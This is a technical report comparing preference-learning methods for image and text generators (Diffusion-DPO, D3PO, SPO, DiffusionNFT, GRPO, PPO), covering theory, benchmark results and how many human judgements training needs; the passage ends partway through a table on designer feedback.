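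Diffusion-DPO takes little computation because it trains on an existing set of judged images and generates none during training. Wallace and colleagues used it to further train SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on about 851,000 preference pairs. On one standard set of prompts, people preferred the resulting model's images 69% of the time over those from the full original system, which included an extra refining model. This is better evidence of aesthetic improvement than a rise in an automatic score, because people judged the images.

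D3PO, from *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023), combines DPO with DDPO's idea of treating steps as actions. It applies the DPO loss at every step:

L = −Σ_t log σ( β log( p_θ(x^w_{t−1} | x^w_t, c) / p_ref(x^w_{t−1} | x^w_t, c) ) − β log( p_θ(x^l_{t−1} | x^l_t, c) / p_ref(x^l_{t−1} | x^l_t, c) ) )

These step probabilities are exact. However, D3PO needs a record of how the generator made each image, so a collection of finished images isn't enough. It also assumes that every step towards the winner was better than the matching step towards the loser. If a poster wins because of its lettering, D3PO rewards its dull colours too. When automatic scores replaced people's choices in the original tests, D3PO did about as well as methods that received the scores themselves. With human feedback, it also produced fewer distorted images.

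Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), which Zhanhao Liang, Yuhui Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, compares images at each denoising step instead. From one noisy image, x_t, the generator makes several candidates for the next step. A preference model that can score noisy images selects the best and the worst, and the DPO loss trains the generator on that pair. A randomly chosen candidate then becomes the starting point for the next comparison. The loss has the same form as D3PO's, except that the winner and loser share x_t.

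Because the candidates start from the same picture, they have nearly the same layout and differ mostly in detail. SPO can therefore isolate small aesthetic differences that a comparison of two finished posters would confuse with differences in content. In its developers' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, SPO improved aesthetics more than earlier DPO methods. However, it needs a learned judge, which DPO was meant to avoid. It probably also helps less when a poster's main weakness is its layout.

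*CoCA* describes the training signal from DPO-style methods as relatively coarse and their gains in perceptual quality as typically incremental. It proposes a competing reinforcement learning method, so its assessment isn't neutral, but D3PO's treatment of the dull colours illustrates how the signal can be coarse.

### Learning from finished images with noise added

A simpler method is to generate images with the model, score them, add noise to them, and repeat the usual training with more weight on the images that scored well. Black and colleagues found this less effective than DDPO. According to *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it fails because positive weights never push the model away from poor images, and because repeated weighting concentrates the model on fewer and fewer images until it collapses.

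DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the missing push. It converts each image's score into a number r between 0 and 1, and builds two predictions from the network's velocity v_θ:

positive prediction: v⁺ = v_old + β · (v_θ − v_old)

negative prediction: v⁻ = v_old − β · (v_θ − v_old)

The velocity v_old comes from an earlier or slowly updated copy of the model, and β is a step-size setting, not the weight of a KL penalty. The negative prediction is the mirror image of the positive one. The loss compares both with the true velocity v, which is known because the training program added the noise itself:

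L = r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

Suppose the velocity is a single number, the old prediction is 0, β is 1, and the true velocity for a certain poster is −1. If the poster is good, with an r of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is −0.6, which is closer to the true velocity. If r is 0.5, the best prediction stays at 0. If the poster is poor, with an r of 0.2, the best prediction is +0.6, which is further from the true velocity. Plain reward weighting would pull the model towards the poor poster too, but less strongly than towards the good one.

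DiffusionNFT doesn't need probabilities or a record of the steps, so it works with any sampler and any reward. It still has to generate and score new images in every round. Liao and colleagues show that its update is equivalent to training with positive and negative weights, plus a pull back towards the old model. Training becomes unstable if this pull is too weak and slow if it is too strong. Their method, stable signed flow reinforcement (SIFR), adjusts the pull automatically to keep the model's change in each round within a fixed limit. When they removed the negative weights from SIFR, the model collapsed even with the limit in place.

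In November 2026, Liao and colleagues trained generators on a combination of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a measure of how well images match their prompts. DiffusionNFT raised the LAION aesthetic score, which wasn't part of the reward, from 5.96 to 6.12 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 5.95 to 6.42 on a generator with 64 billion parameters. SIFR reached 6.15 and 6.62. These are again automatic scores, and they come from the developers of SIFR, which competes with DiffusionNFT.

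### Which methods are current?

Liao and colleagues note that image generation, unlike language modelling, has not settled on a standard method. DDPO and DPOK now serve mainly as baselines and sources of ideas for later methods. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes rapid growth in work based on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, including versions for video, speech and 3D objects. Methods that learn from noised images, such as DiffusionNFT, are the other very active group, with several new variants in 2026. One of the year's large commercial systems still uses two older methods, DPO and ReFL.

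### Wan-Image, a production system

*Wan-Image* (2026) describes an image generator that Alibaba released in April 2026 for professional work such as posters and product pictures. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, Alibaba trains the model on human preferences. The company trains its own aesthetic annotators, monitors the quality of their judgements, and sorts the data by subject. It also keeps the prompts for this stage separate from those used in fine-tuning, so that the model can't get high rewards by reproducing images it has memorised.

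Alibaba first tested its reward models in the usual way, on a held-out part of the same annotated data, but found that good results there didn't reliably predict usefulness for reinforcement learning. So it built a benchmark from more varied sources and used it to choose the reward model's design, size, training data and loss function. This fits the finding of Razin and colleagues that a reward model's accuracy on a familiar dataset is a poor guide to how well other models learn from it.

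The training itself, which Alibaba calls Cascade RL, runs in successive stages that improve different qualities of the images. It combines four methods:

- DPO
- ReFL
- DenseGRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO that replaces the single final reward with denser feedback during denoising
- ReFMA, an in-house method that uses the reward model's gradient and an "anchor" to balance training across noise levels

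The stages don't necessarily follow the order of the list. Alibaba says training in stages helps it extract the fine-grained signals needed to improve the more subjective qualities.

Some of the final quality also comes from a separate language model that rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. For posters and interface designs, it plans the composition and describes each element in detail. Alibaba trained this language model with ordinary GRPO, which is straightforward because the model outputs text.

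Alibaba measures the results with a "win score", which is the share of comparisons that the model wins, plus half the share in which both images are good. Cascade RL improved this score by 15% to 50% over the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, so a score of 0.40 would rise to between 0.46 and 0.60. The gains covered realism, correct anatomy and text as well as beauty, so they don't measure taste alone. Alibaba reports them for the whole cascade, so it's unclear how much each of the four methods contributed.

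## Which route gives better results, and under what conditions?

Neither route always gives better results. In experiments with language models, reinforcement learning against a reward model has usually beaten offline DPO, but most of its lead disappears when DPO also trains on fresh outputs that a reward model has ranked. In a controlled comparison on an image generator, offline DPO did better than GRPO on prompts like those in the training data but worse on unfamiliar ones. None of these experiments had people judge which route makes more beautiful posters or more moving stories.

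### Four cases

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the routes under ideal conditions, with unlimited judgements and perfect optimisation. The outcome then depends only on what the reward model and the policy can represent. A reward model can represent the truth if some setting of its weights gives the true scores, and a policy can if some setting gives the ideal policy.

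- If both models can represent the truth, both routes reach the ideal policy.
- If only the reward model can, two-stage training finds the best policy the generator is capable of. DPO never does better and sometimes does worse.
- If only the policy can, DPO reaches the ideal policy. Two-stage training may miss it, because the generator learns from wrong scores.
- If neither can, either route may win. When the two models have exactly the same limits, two-stage training and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can sometimes beat both.

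The jazz club's posters can illustrate all four. Suppose that C is now a masterpiece with a true score of 6, while A and B keep their scores of 0 and 1, and that B and C differ only in their lettering. A reward model that can't see lettering has to give B and C the same score. A generator that can't control lettering has to keep making B and C in their original ratio of 3 to 2, although it can make both more common than A. With β at 1, the average true score minus the KL penalty comes to:

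| Model that misses the lettering | Two-stage training | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| Generator only | 2.36 | 2.26 |
| Reward model only | 2.26 | 4.41 |
| Both | 2.26 | 2.26 |

When only the generator is limited, two-stage training gives better results because it averages scores, while DPO averages choices. B and C together have an average score of 3, so reinforcement learning cuts A to 5% of the output. DPO uses only people's choices, and they choose B over A 73% of the time and C over A almost every time. Since C can't be chosen more than 100% of the time, the choices barely reflect how much better it is, and DPO leaves A at 16%. Judging new posters from the same generator wouldn't help, because B and C would still appear in a ratio of 3 to 2. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail to close this kind of gap even with a carefully designed method for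 choosing pairs.

Online DPO can give better results when both models are limited, because a limited model can't fit every comparison equally well. A reward model trained on the club's early, amateurish posters may have used its capacity to spot bad layouts, whereas online DPO keeps adjusting to the posters the generator makes now. In this analysis, though, people keep judging new posters for online DPO while the reward model never learns from them, which gives online DPO an advantage unrelated to its loss.

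### Which case does taste belong to?

Two-stage training gives better results when outputs are easier to judge than to produce. For example, people can often recognise a good-looking poster without being able to draw one.

Shi and colleagues give a reason why the same might hold for language models. A reward model only has to score finished texts. A policy writes one token at a time, so at each point it needs to know how good the finished text is likely to be:

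q = β · log E[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) ]

The average E is over the ways the reference model might complete the text so far. Suppose an opening sentence leads to a blurb with a score of 2 half the time and a blurb with a score of 0 otherwise. With β at 1, its q is 1.43. If the reference model finished the blurb well only 10% of the time, q would fall to 0.49, even though people would still give the finished blurbs the same scores. The policy therefore has to learn a target that combines people's taste with the reference model's tendencies, which is harder than learning the scores alone.

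However, this argument holds only if the reward model can represent people's taste, and most reward models tested on writing without obvious errors barely beat chance. A reward model that ignores the prompt or can't read lettering falls under the third row of the table, where learning directly from people's choices works better. If the generator has serious limits too, the theory doesn't predict which route will work better.

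Removing the reward model doesn't help when no single score fits people's taste, such as when preferences form a cycle or an audience splits into camps. DPO's loss still assumes that true scores exist and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Shi and colleagues make the same assumptions.

The researchers checked their four cases with a version of GPT-2 that has 774 million parameters. An existing model that scores harmlessness stood in for people's true opinion. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layers, and to weaken the policy, they froze half of its layers. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO won when only the reward model was. With both weakened, online DPO won again, which the researchers put down to a particularly poor reward model. The results fit the theory, but the "strong" reward model was the stand-in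 for the truth itself, and no developer has one of those for beauty. (With limited data, Shi and colleagues also expect a reward model to need fewer judgements than DPO.)

### What can a reward model add?

Two-stage training sometimes gives better results than direct preference optimisation, which is surprising because both start from the same human choices. A reward model can't contain more information about people than the choices it learned from, and sampling new outputs adds no human opinions. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both routes produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same scores. They then ran experiments to find out why the results differ in practice.

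Researchers trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts using offline and online versions of DPO. Both versions used the same starting model, human comparisons, settings and loss. The offline version learned directly from the comparisons. For the online version, a reward model trained on those comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used less preference data.

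Extra training didn't explain the gap, because both versions took the same number of steps. The quantity of new samples didn't explain it either, since nearly tripling the online version's prompts barely improved its results.

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that a good summary is simpler to recognise than to write. Training a reward model finds a fairly simple scorer that fits people's choices. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple scorer, whereas DPO searches all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the generator was almost as good as a full-sized one at picking the best of several summaries. Ordinary reward models also predicted people's choices on new pairs better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

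If this is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as making. The researchers tried two such tasks:

- For summaries of only two words, with GPT-4o supplying the preferences, online training added about one point at most.
- With a reward that counts how much of a human-written summary's wording the model reproduces, online training added nothing. Anyone who knew enough to score a summary this way could simply write out the human one.

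Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. There are few sensible two-word summaries of a post, so the original pairs may already have covered most of them. In the other task, a reward model can't determine the human's wording for a new post, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help.

### The value of fresh outputs

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about coverage of the possible outputs. It measures coverage by the largest ratio, π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), that a policy could reach. The club's reference model makes C 20% of the time, so a policy that always made C would have a ratio of 5. If the reference model made C once in a thousand posters, the ratio would be 1,000.

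Let K be the largest ratio and ε the average squared error of the learned scores on the reference model's own outputs. The shortfall from the ideal policy is then at most proportional to:

K · √ε

For offline DPO, K has to cover every possible policy, because the loss doesn't restrain outputs outside the data. For two-stage training, the KL penalty means K only has to cover policies fairly close to the reference model. So K is never larger for two-stage training and can be much smaller. This guarantee requires the reward model's scores to stay within limits, which a developer can ensure by clipping them.

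Offline DPO doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will avoid outputs the reference model never produces. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example in which a policy minimises DPO's loss while assigning 90% of its probability to such an output. PPO assigns that output zero probability, because the penalty for diverging from the reference model would otherwise be infinite.

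Song and colleagues turned the argument into a method called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It uses DPO's loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh outputs. Nobody judges the fresh outputs, so HyPO needs no reward model. On the Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate with GPT-4 as the judge from 42% to 46% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44% to 51% for one with 2.8 billion. The models also stayed closer to the reference model, with KL divergences 40% and 29% lower than DPO's.

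Part of the value of fresh outputs therefore comes from showing how the policy is changing, even when the outputs aren't judged. This probably doesn't account for all of their value, because HyPO's win rates were still below those that earlier work reported for PPO, and in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues the online version did better although both versions used the same form of regularisation.

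Coverage matters in practice when training a model on taste, because developers often want to use outside work, such as a collection of award-winning posters, and very few of those posters may resemble the generator's own.

### Language models in practice

A comparison between the routes can change the loss, whether the outputs are newly generated, the quality of the reward model and the amount of computing all at once, and the early comparisons usually changed several of these. The original DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, found that DPO could beat PPO, a result that Shi and colleagues attribute to a weak reward model. Most results in 2024 favoured PPO. According to Shi and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when PPO used large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model.

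*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods using the same starting models and preference data, with up to about 61,000 examples. PPO did better on average across all the datasets. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. It also led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. AlpacaEval 2 is the closest of these tests to a judgement of taste, though its scores depend more on helpfulness than on beauty.

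In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the loss separately from the effect of how recently the outputs were generated. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. The same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers in every run. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request as a pair. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers in advance. In the "semi-online" runs, the answers came from a copy of the model that was updated every five or ten training steps.

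| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

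The names in brackets are the judges. Moving from offline to online DPO gained 12 to 30 points. Replacing online DPO with GRPO changed the result by at most 8 points, up or down depending on the test and the judge. Training on fresh outputs therefore mattered much more than the choice of loss. The online runs also used more compute to generate answers, which may explain some of the gain.

The semi-online results suggest that the outputs don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. On maths problems, DPO with an update only every 100 steps did as well as the fully online version. This is encouraging for developers who want people, rather than a reward model, to judge each new batch. But the runs on open-ended requests lasted 1,500 steps, so an update every ten steps would still mean 150 rounds of judging, far more than most panels of designers could manage.

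All these scores come from language-model judges, which may share preferences with the reward model, so some of the gain could be over-optimisation that people wouldn't like. The scores also depend on which model is the judge. Online DPO scores 83% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, but 60% with GPT-4o.

### DPO against GRPO for images

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro. Unlike a diffusion model, Janus-Pro generates an image token by token, as a language model generates text, so both methods can calculate an image's probability exactly.

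GRPO and DPO used the same 5,600 prompts and the same reward model, with four images per prompt. GRPO generated its images during training, while DPO used images from the starting model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring image for each prompt. The comparison also matched computing time. With the scorer HPS, for example, DPO took 2.99 hours and GRPO 2.92, including the time to generate and score the images.

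They tested the models on T2I-CompBench, whose detailed prompts resemble the training prompts, and on GenEval, whose short prompts begin with "a photo of":

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
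| T2I-CompBench's own measures | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO beat GRPO by 3.4 to 7.8 points on the familiar kind of prompt, but GRPO led by 0.6 to 1.9 points on the unfamiliar kind, where DPO with HPS or ImageReward did slightly worse than the untrained model. DPO's lead was largest when the reward was the test's own scoring method, so DPO was especially good at fitting the target it was given.

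More computing didn't put GRPO ahead of DPO on familiar prompts. With 16 images per prompt, GRPO reached 52.0 using HPS, still below DPO's 53.9 with four images. DPO's score rose to 55.2 with eight images but fell to 52.9 with 16. Tong and colleagues suggest that picking the best and worst images from a large set introduces bias. Judging new pairs after each round of DPO raised its score slightly, from 53.9 to 55.3 after three rounds.

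These results seem to contradict those of Lanchantin and colleagues, who found offline DPO far behind. One possible explanation is that DPO moved Janus-Pro further from its starting point in the same amount of time, which could account for both its higher scores on familiar prompts and its lower scores elsewhere. Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence would test this.

The choice of reward model mattered about as much as the choice of method on GenEval. UnifiedReward gave the best result with both methods and was also the best at picking one of four finished images. Using a reward model to pick the best of four images gave GenEval scores between 82.1 and 84.5, higher than any of the trained models. This takes no training, but the generator has to make four images for every request.

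Both tests check whether the image contains the right objects, colours, shapes, numbers and positions, and neither measures beauty directly. HPS and ImageReward both learned partly from people's taste, but an image that became more attractive without following its prompt any better would not have scored higher here. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how the methods fit and generalise, but weak evidence about which makes better-looking images.

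### Which comparisons isolate the method?

The experiments changed different things:

| Comparison | Loss | Outputs | Reward model | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Different | Fresh or fixed | PPO only | More for PPO |
| Swamy and colleagues, online or offline DPO | Same | Fresh or fixed | Online only | Same steps, more sampling online |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online or offline DPO | Same | Fresh or fixed | Shared | More sampling online |
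| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO or GRPO | Different | Fresh for both | Shared | Sampling throughout for both |
| Tong and colleagues, DPO or GRPO | Different | Fresh or fixed | Shared | Matched |

Only the comparison between online DPO and GRPO changes the loss while training both methods on fresh outputs from the current model, and the difference in results was small and inconsistent. This fits the theory, because both losses have the same ideal policy and both methods use the same scores.

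In every row where the runs shared a reward model, DPO learned from that model's rankings, so these experiments don't test DPO's main attraction, which is that it doesn't need a reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues do test this, and in both the version with a reward model did better. But reward models are fairly reliable on the tasks involved, summarising posts and answering questions. With a reward model that barely beats chance at recognising good writing, the advantage of using one could shrink or reverse.

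### Reinforcement learning for creative writing

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve stories. Their generative reward model matched screenwriters' choices more often than a Bradley-Terry scorer did, and they used it to train a story-writing model with 72 billion parameters. That model had already been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, and then to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Each training prompt included a setting, an outline and character descriptions.

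The program turned the reward model's comparisons into scores for GRPO by picking one story in each group at random as a reference. Every other story scored +1 if the reward model ranked it above the reference and −1 if it didn't.

Human annotators then compared the finished writer's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
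| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry scorer | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The full system also gave extra weight to some outputs during training, such as those on which the model was confident but wrong. To isolate the effect of the reward model, Li and colleagues trained another story-writing model with the same weighting but with the Bradley-Terry reward model. People still preferred the full system's stories 62.7% of the time. Researchers rarely change only the reward model and then have people judge the resulting stories. In this case, the better reward model led to clearly better stories.

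The paper does not make clear whose taste the writer learned. According to the main text, screenwriters judged the original pairs, but an appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and mentions human judgements only in passing. Either way, the human comparisons of the finished stories are good evidence of improvement.

*UniCreative*, from Wei and colleagues, applied GRPO to smaller models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and skipped the usual imitation stage. A text gained 2 points for winning a comparison and lost 2 for losing one. It also lost 5 points if the model planned a short piece or failed to plan a long one, and up to 5 more if the length was wrong.

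On WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks, training raised the largest model's score from 77.1 to 82.4 and the smallest model's from 63.1 to 73.7. In the literature and art category, the largest model's score rose from 73.7 to 80.8. The share of its short Chinese greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%.

These gains are harder to interpret than those of Li and colleagues. A language model scored the WritingBench responses, and most of the benchmark's categories cover practical writing, such as finance and law. The reward model was trained on 6,000 preferences from the same greetings dataset that provided the short-text test, so the writing model was trained towards preferences similar to those it was tested on. The penalties for planning and length were also larger than the reward for winning a comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing a suitable format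 rather than from writing better sentences.

Neither project trained a DPO version of its writer, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning was the better route. Both used GRPO, so the results also don't show whether a critic helps with stories.

### Taste alone, with people as judges

DPO and reinforcement learning have been tested on taste in separate experiments. People preferred SDXL's images after Diffusion-DPO to those of the original system, and they preferred the stories Li and colleagues' model wrote after reinforcement learning to those it wrote before. Both experiments compared a trained model with one that lacked the training, and they involved different kinds of work. The direct comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning described here used automatic judges or tested other qualities, and none had people choose between the two methods' outputs on taste alone.

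A fair test would train three copies of one generator, all based on the same set of designers' choices. One copy would use offline DPO directly on those choices. The other two would use online DPO and GRPO, with a single reward model fitted to the same choices. All three would get the same amount of compute, and designers who hadn't supplied any training data would compare the results without knowing which method made them. The difference between online DPO and GRPO would measure the effect of the loss, and comparing both with offline DPO would show whether the reward model and the outputs generated during training were worth the compute they require.

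## How many human judgements does training need?

Researchers have trained models on anything from 30 usable comparisons to 5.6 million votes. The number needed depends on how much the judges agree, how much the model has already learned and which outputs people compare. In the largest test so far, two thirds of the gain from extra votes came as the number rose from 10,000 to 100,000. In a much smaller study, 181 marked-up screenshots improved a web page generator more than 1,063 quick rankings did, though the study's design favoured that result.

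### Judgements, generated outputs and computing

"Sample efficient" can mean that a method needs few human judgements, generates few outputs during training, or uses little computing. Reducing one of these can increase another.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes training image generators at Arena, a company whose website asks visitors to vote for which of two anonymous models' outputs they prefer. The reward model learned from about 5.6 million of these votes. A full training run then generated 172,800 images (1,152 in each of 150 rounds). People judged none of those images, so generating half as many would have reduced the computing needed but not the number of votes.

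Wei, Pu and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO by the outputs generated and computing used, and their comparison involved no human judgements. Offline DPO generates no outputs during training and takes little computing, but it may still need more human judgements than two-stage training.

### Why DPO may need more judgements

Shi and colleagues analyse a case in which only a few features of an output matter to people. Suppose a program can measure d features of each poster, and the true score is a weighted sum in which only k of the weights differ from zero. Such a score is called sparse. After n comparisons, the average squared error in the learned score gaps is of this order:

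DPO: at least d / n

Reward model that exploits sparsity: k · log d / n

With 1,000 features, ten of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, the error is 0.1 for DPO and 0.007 for the reward model, ignoring constant factors. The square root gives the typical error in a single gap, which is 0.32 for DPO and 0.08 for the reward model. When poster C leads poster B by only 1, DPO's error is large enough to matter, but the reward model's hardly does. By these formulas, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to match the reward model's accuracy.

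DPO needs more judgements because the policy's target also depends on the reference model. The proof considers outputs of two tokens. People's opinion of the first token depends on k of the d features, but the reference model's probabilities for the second token can depend on all d.

The example goes further than the theorem. Shi and colleagues prove the lower limit for DPO only when n is at least about d², which here means a million comparisons. The reward model's error of 0.007 also assumes a method that in effect considers all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten features. A method that a computer can run in reasonable time is guaranteed only an error of at most √(k · log d / n). With 10,000 comparisons that is 0.083, hardly better than DPO's 0.1, and with a million it is 0.008, worse than DPO's 0.001. A practical method may beat its guarantee, but the proof doesn't establish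 that a practical reward model needs fewer judgements than DPO.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs about which answer was better or safer. As the number of pairs fell, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. This supports their conclusion, but not necessarily their explanation, because the reward model didn't use a special method for sparse scores. However, online DPO's lead in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments didn't grow when preference data were scarcer, which is some evidence against a growing gap.

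### Is taste sparse?

Shi and colleagues think sparse preferences are common. Someone choosing a phone may care mainly about the price, and a few factors may decide whether someone likes a film. They cite a study by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of the features. In the example with 1,000 features, that would be 42 to 75 features instead of ten. The reward model's error would then be between 0.03 and 0.05, and its advantage over DPO would shrink from 14 times to two or three times.

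Whether taste is sparse also depends on how the features are defined. A preference for posters with one clear focal point needs only one feature if the list includes "has a clear focal point", but might need thousands if the list consists of pixel colours. Kao and colleagues apply this by using short rubrics, with weights that came from only 256 preference pairs.

A short list of features can capture a fair amount of film taste, but far from all of it. *GenZ* (2025) describes a system that looks for nameable features of films, then uses them to predict where each film belongs on a map of Netflix users' tastes. One useful feature was a link to the composer John Williams, which films of different genres share. A weighted sum of features reached a similarity of about 0.59 to the true positions, where 1 is perfect. A neural network with more features reached 0.52, and GPT-5 reached 0.5 without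 this training.

Some of what stated criteria miss may not be in the work itself. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examines what they miss. Two language models read texts that the criteria had overrated or underrated and described how they differed, and the researchers turned 89 of the descriptions into measurements. Their categories include properties that nobody could judge from the text alone, such as how it compares with other texts or what people in its field believe. Posters probably have such properties too. A style that looks fresh this year may look tired after a hundred imitations, and a list of the poster's own features would not capture that change.

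### What Arena gained from more votes

To find out how much extra votes help, Ban and colleagues saved copies of their reward model at several points during training. They used each copy to train FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter image generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each trained generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts.

| Votes seen by the reward model | Approximate updates to the reward model | Win rate over the original generator |
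|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 500 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 5,400 | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in votes raised the win rate by seven points, while the next 56-fold increase raised it by only 3.5. The margin of error for the last win rate is about 2.5 points each way, so the difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes could easily be due to chance.

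The low result for 10,000 votes may be a poor measure of how much a model can learn from that many. The reward model processed about 1,000 votes per update and saw each vote once, so the copy trained on 10,000 votes had received only about ten updates. A model trained for several passes over the same votes might have done better. The experiment changes the number of votes and the amount of training together, so it can't separate their effects.

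Each result also comes from a single run. The researchers saved five versions of the generator in each run and reported the one that did best on the test prompts, which probably makes all four win rates slightly too high.

The choice of judge also matters. Ban and colleagues repeated the training with PickScore, which had learned from about a tenth as many choices, in place of their own reward model. Gemini preferred the generator trained with Arena's 5.6 million votes, giving it 64.2% against 58.1% for the PickScore version. GPT-5.4 preferred the PickScore version, giving it 61.1% against 56.1%. In blind voting by people on Arena's website, the generator trained with all the votes was rated 57 points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 58% of contests between them. People didn't vote on the versions trained with fewer votes.

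The training recipe combined votes with rubric rewards, which check whether an image follows its prompt. Without the rubrics, the reward model trained on all the votes produced a win rate of only 50.7%, lower than the win rate with 10,000 votes and the rubrics. A developer with limited money may therefore gain more from writing good criteria than from collecting millions of votes.

### A few dozen comparisons of handwriting

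Kuwata, Mibayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, worked at the other extreme. They trained their generator on about 91,000 images of printed characters, then on 30 handwritten characters in the style it had to imitate. For each of four styles, the generator made two versions of each of 1,333 characters, and one of the researchers picked the better version where there was a clear difference.

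Usually there wasn't. The researcher looked at 5,332 pairs and kept 463, or 9%. Diffusion-DPO then trained a separate generator for each style, and two university students rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Style | Usable pairs | Readability before and after | Faithfulness to the style before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calligraphy of Etsuzan Tawara | 30 | 3.96 → 4.08 | 4.31 → 3.87 |
| Brush | 134 | 4.44 → 4.55 | 4.12 → 3.83 |
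| Marker | 122 | 4.49 → 4.73 | 4.03 → 4.12 |
| Pen | 177 | 4.65 → 4.77 | 4.65 → 4.68 |

Readability improved in every style, but the two most expressive styles became less faithful. Kuwata and colleagues suggest that training treated details such as fading ink as noise, and that 30 pairs were too few for the calligraphy. The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the brush style had more pairs than the marker style and still became less faithful.

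The judging instructions probably contributed. They put a clean background first, legible strokes second and style third, so a more readable character could win even if it looked less like brushwork. More judgements under the same instructions might only have strengthened the preference for legibility.

It's also unclear how much DPO itself contributed, because the training loss included terms that rewarded imitating the winning images, and the researchers didn't test those terms alone. Still, the study shows that a specialised generator can change noticeably after about a hundred comparisons, and that training on a label that covers several qualities can improve one and worsen another.

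### Rankings, comments, sketches and revisions

Designers rarely spend their working day choosing between two finished pages. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* tested whether other kinds of feedback would teach a model more. The participants were 21 professional designers at Apple, with between two and more than 30 years of experience. Each spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, in random order:

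- Ranking: choose the better of two generated web pages.
- Commenting: write a list of criticisms of one page.
- Sketching: mark areas of a page and attach a comment to each.
- Revising: edit the page in design software.

A ranking is already a preference pair. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow the designer's advice, with the new page as the winner and the old page as the loser. For revisions, the designer's edited page was the winner.

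Six members of the research team then saw a sample of the pairs, without knowing which page had won, and chose the page they thought was better designed.

| Feedback | Number collected | Average time for each | Team chose the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
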